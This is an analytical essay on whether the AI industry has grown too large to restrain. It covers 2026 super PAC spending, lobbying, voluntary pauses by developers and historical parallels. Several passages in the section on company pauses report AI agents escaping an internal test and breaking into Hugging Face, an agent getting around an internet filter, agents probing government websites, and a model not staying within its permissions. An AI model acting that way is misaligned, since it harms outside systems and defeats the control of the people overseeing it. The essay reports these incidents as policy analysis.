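Companies with this much to lose have good reason to resist restraint, and two events in 2026 give some idea of how well they can. Groups with money from AI companies and investors spent heavily on congressional races in the US midterm elections on November 3. OpenAI and Anthropic also held back some of their own work that year. Neither event fully tested the companies' ability to resist restraint, because voters were not deciding on a binding limit on AI models and the companies set the terms of their own pauses.

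### Two networks with opposite aims

Most of the AI money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Two networks did most of the spending. One, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national standard that would override state laws. Its main donors are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, who gave $25 million together, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

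Public First wants stricter AI safeguards. Its nonprofit arm raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending Anthropic's money on elections. The condition may make little practical difference, because the nonprofit can use that money for other expenses and spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

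Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million of his own money. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave its super PAC more than $2 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Many of these employees presumably own shares that strict rules could make less valuable, so a large personal stake in AI does not always lead people to oppose restraint.

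| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41 or 42 | 10 |
| Share who won | 85–88% | 59% |

These figures come from NDTV Profit, which counted 41 winners in Leading the Future's 48 races when two were still undecided. One of the two was the Senate race in Mississippi, where the network had backed the Republican incumbent, Cindy Hyde-Smith. She lost to Scott Colom, according to PBS News' *Scott Colom wins Senate election in Mississippi* (2026), so the final count is 41 or 42, depending on the other race.

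Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page from a campaign-finance tracker, lists a lower total for that network, at $37.3 million across 50 federal races. This matches the $27.4 million that UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* gives for primaries, plus about $10 million spent on the general election. The $54 million figure probably also includes state races, running costs and advertising that doesn't support or oppose a specific candidate.

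### The campaign against Alex Bores

The networks' most expensive race was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th District. One candidate, state assemblyman Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's transparency law for AI developers. Leading the Future spent just over $8 million against him, and he was the only congressional candidate it campaigned against that year.

The network was apparently copying Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. In 2024 Fairshake spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Brown lost, and Fairshake's campaign served as a warning to other politicians.

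Bores also lost, with 35 percent to Micah Lasher's 39 percent with most votes counted, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*. AI groups spent about $27 million in total on the race, but those that favor AI safety spent well over twice as much supporting Bores as Leading the Future spent opposing him, so AI money alone can't explain the result. Lasher also had endorsements from the governor and the district's longtime congressman, and at least $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. If Bloomberg's money is counted with Leading the Future's, each side spent $18–19 million.

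Lasher, who defeated Bores, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result did not elect an opponent of regulation. In his victory speech he promised not to take his cues from either AI company. The campaign against Bores may still have frightened other politicians. That would be hard to detect, because a legislator who quietly drops an AI bill leaves no record of the reason.

Leading the Future also lost some support as a result. Brockman backed out of a planned second donation of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected. The investor Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. Brown, whose defeat two years earlier was Fairshake's best-known victory, won back a Senate seat in November after campaigning on voters' worries about data centers.

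### A Senate seat in South Carolina

In the general election, Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, than on any other candidate. Two of its committees spent about $4.8 million supporting her. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, 46.7 percent to 51.1 percent, in a state that Donald Trump won by 18 points in 2024.

Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline" and attacked her over the industry's money. This may have hurt Graham, but the order of events makes it difficult to tell. One of the two committees, Building the Future, began running ads only in mid-October, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* reports that it joined the race as the seat looked increasingly at risk. The network spent the money because Graham was in trouble, so her loss is weak evidence that the money did harm.

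Republicans also lost statewide races in Texas, Ohio and Mississippi. By November 11 Democrats had a 55–44 majority in the Senate, with Alaska undecided, according to Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026). Exit polls from CBS News (2026) point to economic issues as a main cause. With a national swing that large, Graham might have lost even if data centers had not been an issue.

### Why the win rates mislead

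Leading the Future's high win rate is weak evidence of its influence. Suppose a network backs 40 candidates in safe seats, 97 percent of whom would win without its help, and eight in difficult seats, 40 percent of whom would. Even if its money changes no results, it can expect about 39 winners from the first group and three from the second, or 42 out of 48.

The network did choose many safe seats. Sledge found that, as of late October, only 5 percent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races. But a safe seat can have a competitive primary. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reports that the network spent on primaries in reliably Republican districts, where the winner usually goes on to Congress. That spending may well have determined who won some of those primaries, an effect that can't be seen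 in the November results.

Public First's lower rate isn't a good measure of failure either. It spent nearly a quarter of its money on Bores, and it backed several Republicans in a year when Republicans did badly. In Florida's 25th District, it spent about $857,000 on the Republican, Scott Singer, while Leading the Future spent about $260,000 on the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz. Moskowitz won by five points, which Leading the Future could claim as a victory over its rival, but its own Republican candidates in Montana and North Carolina lost close races to Democrats. Party seems to have mattered far more than AI policy in all three districts.

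Many of the ads weren't about AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) quotes one that praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, because he "fought back against MAGA," Trump's political movement. Another called Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior." Leading the Future had supported both men. Someone who voted for either man because of these ads was not voting for light regulation of AI.

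The winning candidates the network backed may not vote the way it wants either. McAdams has called for federal guardrails. The network also spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and then came out in favor of state AI rules that its donors oppose. In these cases, the network probably bought only a better chance of getting a meeting.

### What voters thought of AI

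In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that large majorities did not want a data center in their community. Data centers were a major factor, though not the most important one, in how more than half of voters chose.

Some voters could act on this directly, through local ballot measures on whether to allow or restrict data centers. They rejected the data centers in 40 of 41 cases, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). These votes are the clearest example of binding restraint in 2026. They also go against Lindblom's account, in which the fear of losing investment deters communities from restricting industry. Voters turned the data centers down even though CBS News had found earlier in the year that more people thought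 they would help local tax revenue than hurt it.

The votes put only a small part of the industry's stake at risk, though. A company that can't build in one town can usually build in another after some delay. The loss would be much larger if hundreds of towns, or a state, passed the same measure.

Dislike of AI also doesn't necessarily change how people vote for Congress. Most Republicans opposed a data center in their area, yet most of them voted Republican even though their party had been friendlier to the industry. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) gives Republicans in Congress an average score of 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97, on a five-point scale where five means strong support.

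### Lobbying and the size of the spending

AI companies also spent record amounts lobbying the federal government. From July to September, Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a total of $5.79 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The watchdog group POGO puts the total at $7.5 million, 61 percent more than a year earlier. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting, because Nvidia uses the tax code's definition of lobbying and the other two use the lobbying law's. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) notes that spending rose as the industry faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation.

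The older technology companies still spend more on lobbying. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter and Microsoft at least $2 million (UA.News, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*). But the AI developers are catching up. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million (Digi.no, *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*).

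All of this is tiny next to the industry's stake. The four large technology companies plan to invest $730 billion in 2026, or $83 million an hour, so Leading the Future's $54 million equals 39 minutes of that investment. The sum was modest even within the election, in which Elon Musk spent more than $445 million and Fairshake spent $166 million.

Olson's reasoning would predict more spending. If a two-year delay would cost a single large developer $260 billion, a $54 million campaign would pay for itself by lowering the chance of that delay by about 0.02 percentage points. The industry could easily afford a campaign ten times as large.

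One explanation is that nobody in the industry thought a delay was likely, so there was little to prevent. Another is that campaign money had stopped helping. Leading the Future began with around $100 million and had just over $20 million left at the end, which suggests that the network was short of races where it could help, at least by the autumn. In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Either way, the 2026 elections can't show what the industry would do if Congress came close to passing a costly limit.

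### What the new Congress and the states can do

The Democrats who take control of Congress in January include Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote major AI laws in their states. Public First supported both candidates. Senator Ed Markey has said technology executives should expect a large number of subpoenas. Investigations don't need the president's agreement, so they are the easiest way for the new majority to pressure the industry.

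Passing a law is much harder. As Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election, AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. With 55 seats, Democrats would need at least five Republicans, or four if they also win Alaska. Trump could then veto the bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. An industry can stop a law by blocking it at any one of these steps, sometimes with the support of only a few senators.

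The bills that companies named in their lobbying reports for July to September mostly address issues other than restraining AI. The AI Overwatch Act concerns export controls, and the Kids Online Safety Act has some provisions on AI. The Ratepayer Protection Act would make data center developers pay electricity costs that now fall on households.

On October 29, progressive House Democrats introduced a resolution against bailing out AI companies if the boom collapses, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). A resolution like this wouldn't slow AI development, but if it led lenders to expect no bailout, they might charge more for the loans that pay for data centers.

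The states have gone further, although mainly with rules about disclosure. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to WXXI News. Leading the Future's main goal is a federal standard that would override such laws. Passing that standard would also take 60 votes in the Senate, so the obstacles to federal limits on the industry also protect the state laws.

### Pauses and promises by the companies

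While politicians argued about rules, the leading developers made and withdrew several limits of their own.

| Event | What the companies gave up | For how long | Did it depend on rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's new policy, February | Nothing; it withdrew a promise to pause | No end date | Yes |
| OpenAI's first pause, August | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | No |
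| OpenAI's second pause, September | Most work on its most capable models that involved tools | Until it trusted new safeguards | No |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | A public release in October | Unknown | No |
| Amodei's call to slow down, September | Some privacy, by letting in outside evaluators | No period set | The slowdown did, the evaluators did not |
| White House accord, September | Some control, through audits and board oversight | No pause | Six companies signed together |
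| Amodei's statement, November | Nothing immediately | "As long as is necessary" | He set no such condition |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it thinks it needs as its models become more dangerous. An earlier version included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate, but the version that took effect on February 24 dropped it. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change therefore removed the promise for close races, when Anthropic would lose the most customers by pausing.

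OpenAI's pauses followed accidents. In July its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On August 18 OpenAI said it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days later it began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

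On September 20, an agent in training got around an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused other work in which its most capable models used tools. The Associated Press instead attributed the wider pause to agents having probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards.

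Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it had permission to do. Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI gave up only the extra sales a better model would have brought in.

Between OpenAI's two pauses, Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed letting independent evaluators work inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first. Altman agreed with the essay and also promised to let evaluators in, according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that AI companies didn't need to slow down together.

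Amodei's position resembles Du Pont's in 1986, when the company supported limits that would also bind its competitors. Amodei has much the same reason to want shared limits, since a delay hurts a developer far more when its rivals are exempt.

On September 29, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Google, Meta and xAI met Trump at the White House and signed an agreement to police themselves through internal controls, board oversight and outside audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding," though nobody can enforce it. It contains no delay or cap, and the audits will cost the companies very little compared with their revenue. But all six accepted the same terms, so none had to worry that a rival would save money by refusing.

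On November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei said the company would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required and would "not bend to either business or political pressure," Hindustan Times reported. Taken literally, this goes further than the February policy, because it makes no exception for a close race. But a chief executive's statement is easier to abandon than a written policy, and Anthropic had already changed its written policy once. Its new shareholders will also expect growth, although Anthropic had warned them in its prospectus that its models' abilities might advance faster than its safety measures, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026).

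### How much the pauses cost

These events could mean that AI companies will accept real losses for safety, and that the size of the stake still leaves some room for restraint. OpenAI stopped work twice without asking its competitors to do the same, and it held back a finished product during a close race. It did this while trying to raise money from investors, when a company would normally want to show steady progress.

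They could also mean that companies accept only small losses they can soon recover. If OpenAI were worth the $1.4 trillion valuation it was seeking, delaying all its future profits by two weeks would cost about $5 billion at a 10 percent discount rate, or 0.4 percent of its value. A two-year delay would cost 17 percent. The August pause cost less than $5 billion because it affected only part of OpenAI's training and left its existing products on sale.

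OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. Another attack like the one on Hugging Face could have led to lawsuits, lost customers or strict new laws. The Federal Trade Commission had already demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. A pause that prevents such losses may leave shareholders better off, and if it does, it is weak evidence of how much a company would sacrifice for other people's safety.

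The second interpretation better fits the August pause and the White House accord. It also explains why Anthropic dropped the one pledge that could have forced a long pause while a competitor was close behind. The strongest evidence for the first interpretation is GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI could not know how many customers it would lose to rivals' newer models in the meantime. But OpenAI could still release the model later, and it kept what it had learned from building it.

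None of the developers has agreed with its rivals to slow down, and competition law is one obstacle. Companies that jointly hold back a product may be breaking laws against restricting supply, even if their motive is safety. Between July and September, OpenAI raised with the government the subject of antitrust protection for competitors that share information. An agreement on when to release dangerous models would go much further than sharing information about them, and would probably need broader protection from Congress.

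## How far the size of a stake decides the outcome

The pauses of 2026 were short and voluntary, and no government has yet tried to impose a long one. For now, the best evidence on whether an industry can grow too large to restrain comes from the older cases and research on business influence.

### The case that size decides

A large industry can afford to resist for longer. If AI companies and their investors spent a hundred times as much on elections as Leading the Future did in 2026, the total would be $5.4 billion, less than 1 percent of what the four large technology companies are investing this year.

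A large industry also gives a financial stake to people who never chose to support it. Savers own AI shares through index funds, electricians build the data centers, and utilities borrow to supply them with power. Few of these people would lobby, but officials know that many of them vote. AI spending has probably added between 0.5 and 1 percentage points to American growth over the past year, so a president who stopped it would expect to be blamed for any downturn that followed.

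Delays in regulation also help an industry that is still growing, because its stake gets larger. By the end of this year, the four companies will have invested about $1.4 trillion since 2024. If they spend another $1 trillion in 2027, as Fitzgerald expects, that total will rise by about 70 percent in one year. The makers of lead additives, by contrast, were letting their plants run down, so they had less to defend with each year of delay.

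Fossil fuels fit this account best. Of the older cases, they are the largest stake relative to the world economy, and no treaty limits how much oil, gas or coal anyone produces.

### The case that it does not

Small stakes are not always easy to curb, so size alone does not decide the outcome. In 1925 leaded gasoline had been on sale for less than three years, workers had died making the additive, and several governments had banned it, yet it survived for another half century. The EPA made its deepest cut in lead in 1985, when far more engines, refineries and habits depended on it than in 1925.

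Large stakes have also failed to protect their owners. US utilities had invested the equivalent of about 2.5 percent of the country's GDP in nuclear power and still abandoned plants that were nearly finished. Officials valued the people held by British slaveholders at 9 to 15 percent of Britain's GDP, yet slavery ended in most of the empire within five years of Parliament's vote to abolish it.

Someone who thinks the size of a stake decides the outcome could fairly reply that Parliament had to buy the slaveholders off, and that utilities gave up their reactors mostly for commercial reasons. These points suggest that a large stake makes restraint harder, but not that it makes restraint impossible.

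Whether AI falls within the range of these cases depends on the measure. Its accumulated investment is 3.7 percent of US GDP, well below the slaveholders' stake, but the market value of Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI is about 20 percent of GDP, which is above that stake.

### What research on business influence has found

In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2008), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether money decides policy outcomes. To avoid favoring famous fights, they drew organizations at random from federal lobbying reports, giving more weight to the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each one to name the last issue he or she had worked on. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to what Medicaid pays social workers in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

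The side with more money won about half the time. The side that spent more on lobbying won 52 percent of the issues, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions won 47 percent. According to a summary of the book *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure.

One reason is that rich organizations often had rich opponents, or poor allies who won or lost with them. One side had a large overall advantage in resources on only 19 of the 98 issues. On those issues, the richer side succeeded more often when it wanted to keep existing policy (six of seven issues) than when it wanted to change it (five of twelve).

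Whether the White House pushed for change affected the outcome more than money did. Baumgartner and colleagues estimated that defenders of existing policy had an 88 percent chance of keeping it for two years if the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29 percent chance if it was. They also estimated that having strong rather than weak resources raised the defenders' chance from 76 to 94 percent.

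AI companies are in a strong position against a federal cap, because current law has no cap and they only have to prevent one. They are in a weaker position when they ask Congress to override state AI laws, because they then need a new law themselves. The president's stance could matter more than either side's spending.

These results may not apply to an industry facing limits that threaten its existence. Most of the issues in the book were narrower, and resources might matter more when a company has hundreds of billions of dollars at risk. Baumgartner and colleagues point out that existing policy may already reflect what rich groups won in earlier decades. Their interviews also predate super PACs, which began in 2010. Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues revisit the same 98 issues in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later* to see whether the findings still hold.

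In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper (2011) studied how public attention affects business influence. He compared the rules on hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes, in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Voters seldom follow this subject, and managers largely got the rules they wanted. He attributed their influence to lobbying skill and legislators' deference to their expertise, and gave little weight to campaign donations. In the last chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, he concludes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up."

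Business can win even when the public is paying attention. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) describes Swiss referendums in which business was united but lost on immigration and executive pay. It defeated an inheritance tax after persuading voters that the tax would destroy small and medium-sized family firms. AI companies could similarly warn that a limit on AI would hurt people's retirement savings.

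The local ballot measures of 2026 showed that voters are paying attention to data centers. They probably know much less about how regulators should test a model or who should audit its developer. If Culpepper is right, AI companies will have more influence over the rules for testing and auditing than over where they can build.

Two other studies are about who gains from a restriction. Oye and Maxwell (1994), in *Self-Interest and Environmental Management*, concluded from a set of environmental cases that rules work best when the regulated firms benefit from them. They call such situations "Stiglerian," after the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries often seek regulation for their own advantage. These rules tend to last because the firms lobby to keep them and the costs are spread thinly across everyone else. In "Olsonian" situations, the benefits are spread thinly, and the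 firms that bear the costs have reason to keep fighting the rule.

Du Pont could expect to profit from limits on CFCs by selling replacements. A rule can also create its own supporters, as happened with lead in gasoline. The additive makers gained nothing from the limits, but refiners that had already paid to comply had little reason to want them relaxed.

Colgan, Green and Hale (2021) developed a theory of climate politics in which the owners of fossil fuel assets oppose the owners of homes and other assets that climate change threatens. As the climate warms and policies tighten, both kinds of asset change in value, and their owners gain or lose power. Under this theory, the size of one side's stake is by itself a weaker guide to the outcome, because the other side may have just as much to lose.

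The groups threatened by AI might include publishers, software companies whose products a model could replace, and workers who fear for their jobs. Nobody has reliably estimated how much they could lose in total. Many also use AI or own AI shares, so they may not oppose the industry as clearly as a flooded homeowner might oppose an oil company.

### Five other explanations

Size is only one of the ways in which the cases differ. Five other differences might explain the outcomes as well or better.

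| Case | Could owners sell a substitute? | Did the industry split? | Could people see the harm? | Did others pay for owners' losses? | Did foreign rivals matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Yes, the large producers | Yes | Yes, from 1985 | No, but scarcity raised prices | Yes, and a treaty limited them |
| Leaded gasoline | No, but refiners could | Yes | In 1924 and again in the 1970s | No | Very little |
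| Nuclear power | Utilities could, reactor makers could not | Little | Yes, after 1979 | Yes, customers and taxpayers | Very little |
| Colonial slavery | No | Little | Yes | Yes | Yes, but import duties protected colonial sugar |
| Coal power in Britain and Germany | Some could, with gas or wind | Partly | Partly | In Germany | Partly |
| Oil and gas | Only in part | Little | Partly | No | Yes, and no treaty limits them |
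| AI | Present models, perhaps narrower ones | Yes, over rules | Partly | No such plan | Yes, and no treaty limits them |

Several of these entries are judgments that a historian could dispute. No column separates all the restrained industries from the unrestrained ones.

### A substitute to sell

Du Pont's case is the best evidence that an industry accepts restrictions more easily when it can sell the replacement for the restricted product. The prospect of selling replacements also led competitors to cooperate. Falkner reports that soon after the Montreal Protocol, thirteen CFC producers helped set up joint programs to test whether the alternatives were toxic or harmed the environment.

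The makers of lead additives had no comparable replacement and lost anyway, because refiners could raise octane without them. The slaveholders had no other business to move into, but Parliament abolished slavery anyway. Agreement is easier when the incumbent has its own substitute, but that isn't necessary if someone else can supply one or if the government is willing to impose the loss.

For frontier AI, the nearest substitute is to keep selling present models, which would let developers retain their customers but not the growth that investors have paid for.

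Companies could also sell narrower systems, such as a model that designs proteins but cannot plan or act on its own. These might meet most of the needs of a hospital or a drug company, but not those of a business that wants an AI system able to do any office job. Much of the industry's expected profit depends on such businesses.

Neither option offers the much higher prices that made CFC replacements attractive to Du Pont. A cap on AI would tend to lower prices by increasing competition. A license available to only a few companies might raise them again, but then customers would pay for the restraint and new companies would struggle to enter the market.

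It is also harder to tell whether a substitute is safe for frontier AI than it was for CFCs. Chemists could check whether a compound contained chlorine, yet the industry expanded production of one replacement, HCFC-22, even though scientists warned in 1988 that it might soon become unacceptable. A narrow AI system can be dangerous because of what it does well. For example, a model that only finds flaws in software could help an attacker as much as a defender.

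### A divided industry

Du Pont's support for limits on CFCs in 1986 ended the chemical industry's united opposition. GM's decision to use catalytic converters similarly divided the industries that had defended leaded gasoline. In Britain, companies that could generate electricity from gas had less reason to defend coal.

Sometimes the threat of regulation splits an industry. According to Culpepper, when Britain's government made clear after the financial crisis that it would force large banks to restructure, the banks stopped defending their common interests and each tried to protect its own business. Du Pont may have made a similar calculation once it expected an American rule.

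Division within the industry explains less about nuclear power, which declined without any major part of the industry campaigning for limits. It also explains little about slavery, because the planters and merchants mostly stayed united and bargained over the terms.

AI companies are already divided over regulation, as the two political networks and the reactions to Amodei's essay showed. But Anthropic has promised to buy about $900 billion of computing. No leading developer has told its suppliers that it wants less computing power, a step that would be closer to what Du Pont did in 1988.

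A limit would also affect AI companies differently. A cloud provider with many other customers could tolerate a cap more easily than a company that rents out only AI computing. A leading developer might accept a rule that kept others out, while one close behind would resist it. Governments could use these differences to find allies, but each ally would want terms that suited its own business.

### Harm that people can see

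The ozone hole, the accident at Three Mile Island and the Jamaican revolt of 1831 all made a danger harder to ignore, and governments acted more firmly afterwards.

Leaded gasoline is the main exception. The workers' deaths in 1924 were visible, but that was not enough to bring a lasting ban when the industry controlled much of the information about the harm. The later phase-down depended on blood tests and on a different harm, the damage lead did to catalytic converters.

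People may also act against the part of an industry they can see. Public interest in CFCs fell once most spray cans no longer contained them, although many other products still did.

Data centers could play the same role for AI. Residents can see the building and the electricity bill, so they can organize against a data center, but they can't see a model ignore its instructions in a company's test. The attack on Hugging Face led to pauses at OpenAI and regulators' demands for information, but not to a federal limit on models. If towns keep rejecting data centers, companies may build elsewhere while public pressure for rules on the models themselves weakens.

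### Paying the owners

Slaveholders, German lignite companies and the owners of canceled reactors passed some of their losses on to other people. CFC producers and additive makers were not compensated, so an industry can be curbed without compensation, at least when the stake is small.

Nor can an owner count on it when nobody is obliged to pay, as Ecuador found at Yasuní.

If a two-year delay reduced the combined $6.5 trillion value of Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI by 17.4 percent, their shareholders would lose about $1.1 trillion. British slaveholders received 44 percent of the official valuation in money. By a rough calculation, paying AI shareholders the same share of their loss would cost about $500 billion, or 1.5 percent of US GDP. Britain's payment to slaveholders was 4 to 7 percent of its GDP, if GDP was between £300 million and £500 million.

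The loss could be much larger, since Nvidia depends on new orders, or much smaller, since developers could keep selling their current models. The figure also leaves out cloud providers, utilities and builders. Still, it suggests that a rich country could afford to pay for a delay. Winning votes for the payment would be harder, because most voters expect AI to do more harm than good and many of the largest shareholders are billionaires.

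A promise of compensation could also make the problem worse, because companies that expected the government to refund their spending on data centers would have a reason to build more before the rule took effect. A government could avoid this by paying only for assets that existed on a date before it announced the plan.

### Rivalry between states

A government may refuse to limit an industry if another country would take over the business. Du Pont worried about this after the American aerosol ban and supported a treaty that also applied to its European competitors.

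The legal scholar Cass Sunstein offered a different explanation in "Of Montreal and Kyoto" (2007). He compared the estimated costs and benefits of each agreement for the United States. For CFCs, the EPA's estimated benefits were so much larger than the costs that acting made sense even if other countries did less. By the estimates he used for the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate agreement, Americans would bear large costs and receive small benefits, partly because developing countries had no binding limits.

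This explains, without reference to the absolute size of the industries, why the United States led one negotiation and rejected the other. But the explanation depends heavily on the estimates. Economists who put a higher value on future climate damage calculate a larger American benefit. Governments also don't always follow the cost-benefit analyses they have.

The national calculation is harder for AI than it was for CFCs. The EPA could estimate how many cases of skin cancer each percent of ozone loss would cause. Estimates of the risk of an AI disaster depend on systems that do not exist yet, and experts disagree about both the probability and how much a delay would reduce it. A government that considers a disaster unlikely will see a delay mostly as lost growth, while one that considers it likely could favor a delay even if other countries carried on, provided its own companies were ahead.

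Libecap, an economist who studies environmental agreements, lists four things that make them harder to reach: scientific uncertainty, differences in what countries want, unequal information, and trouble with compliance and new entrants. All four apply to AI; for example, governments cannot easily see what a foreign laboratory is training, and a country outside an agreement could gain customers and military power.

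One reason to think an agreement could work is that few companies can make or design the most advanced chips, much as a small number of firms made most CFCs. Another is that a country can act alone when it controls its own market. Britain abolished slavery while planters in Cuba and Brazil still used enslaved labor, and import duties kept their sugar from competing equally in Britain. A ban on foreign frontier models would similarly protect domestic developers' sales, but it would not prevent the military use of those foreign models.

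Rivalry explains less about leaded gasoline and nuclear power, because most American drivers could not buy fuel abroad and France's reactors did not take customers from American utilities. For AI, rivalry may be the most serious obstacle of the five, and it would remain serious even if the industry were half its size.

### Three arguments about AI's size

Some people in the debate over an AI pause argue that AI is already too large to stop. They say that profit and military advantage will outweigh public opposition, and that a ban on advanced chips would shut down much of Nvidia, destroy jobs and cause a stock market crash that voters would never accept.

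The argument is strongest against a long shutdown that includes hardware and weaker against a temporary delay in new models, which would leave current sales and most servers in place. Technology shares also fell sharply in the autumn of 2026 and the industry kept operating, although the full effect of the fall on spending and jobs may take longer to appear. Officials might still fear a smaller loss if voters could blame them for it.

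Some supporters of a pause argue the opposite, that AI is small. They compare a few thousand researchers and some tens of billions of dollars in funding with 8 billion people and about $360 trillion of world wealth. The funding figure is now far too low. The three AI companies are together worth $6.5 trillion, about 1.8 percent of world wealth.

Private oil and gas companies were worth about 1.7 percent of world wealth in 2023, slightly less than the 1.8 percent for AI, and they have not been easy to limit. As Olson would expect, the owners of the other 98 percent do not act together, and many of them also own AI shares. Comparing a stake with world wealth helps in judging whether humanity could afford a restriction, but it helps very little in predicting who would vote for one.

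Both sides of the debate cite nuclear power. Supporters of a pause point out that American utilities started almost no new reactors for decades, while the rest of the economy kept growing. Opponents see this history as a warning. They argue that regulators keep adding rules and seldom remove them, so a short pause in AI could become a permanent ban that outlasts its purpose.

The history of nuclear power in the United States gives only limited support to either side. The industry's decline began before Three Mile Island, largely for commercial reasons, and regulators who paused operating licenses after the accident resumed issuing them within a year. But a 1976 California law barred new plants until there was a solution to nuclear waste, and that condition kept the restriction in place for decades.

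Germany is a better example of a temporary limit becoming permanent. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, the government announced a three-month moratorium on its older reactors. That summer it passed a law to phase out all the country's reactors, and the last three closed in 2023. The phase-out was deliberate, though. An earlier government had already decided to end nuclear power, and parliament voted for the new deadline.

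Other pauses have been short. Scientists stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, in 1974, and in 1976 American health officials issued safety guidelines that let the work continue. A pause seems easier to lift if it ends on a set date, or when a company installs a particular safeguard, than if it lasts until someone proves AI safe.

The findings of Oye and Maxwell suggest another way a limit could outlast the danger that justified it. If the limit protected the leading developers from new competitors, they might lobby to keep it. A limit that cost every company money would have less support, and the industry would probably keep trying to weaken it.

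### Why the cases cannot settle the question

All of the older cases are famous because someone seriously tried to limit the industry, or because it collapsed. Looking only at these cases can hide the effect of size. Suppose 18 of 20 very large industries are so powerful that no politician ever proposes a serious limit. Governments try to curb the other two and succeed with one. A historian who studies only the attempts would report a success rate of 50 percent, even though governments curbed only 5 percent of the very large industries.

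Baumgartner and colleagues avoided part of this problem by sampling issues at random, including obscure ones that made no progress. But their sample included only issues that a lobbyist was working on. If officials drop an idea because they fear losing investment, as Lindblom described, lobbyists may have no reason to work on it.

There are also too few cases to tell the explanations apart. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, but the table covers only six older cases. Someone arguing that a substitute matters more than compensation, or the reverse, can find a case that seems to prove it.

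The effect of size is also hard to separate from the other explanations. An industry often becomes large because nothing else does its job as cheaply, so large industries tend to lack substitutes. Fossil fuels are enormous, hard to replace, spread across rival states, and a source of income for the governments that would have to limit them. Any one of these traits could explain why no treaty caps their production. To isolate the effect of size, a researcher would need an industry as large as oil with a cheap substitute and no foreign rivals, and none of the older cases comes close to that.
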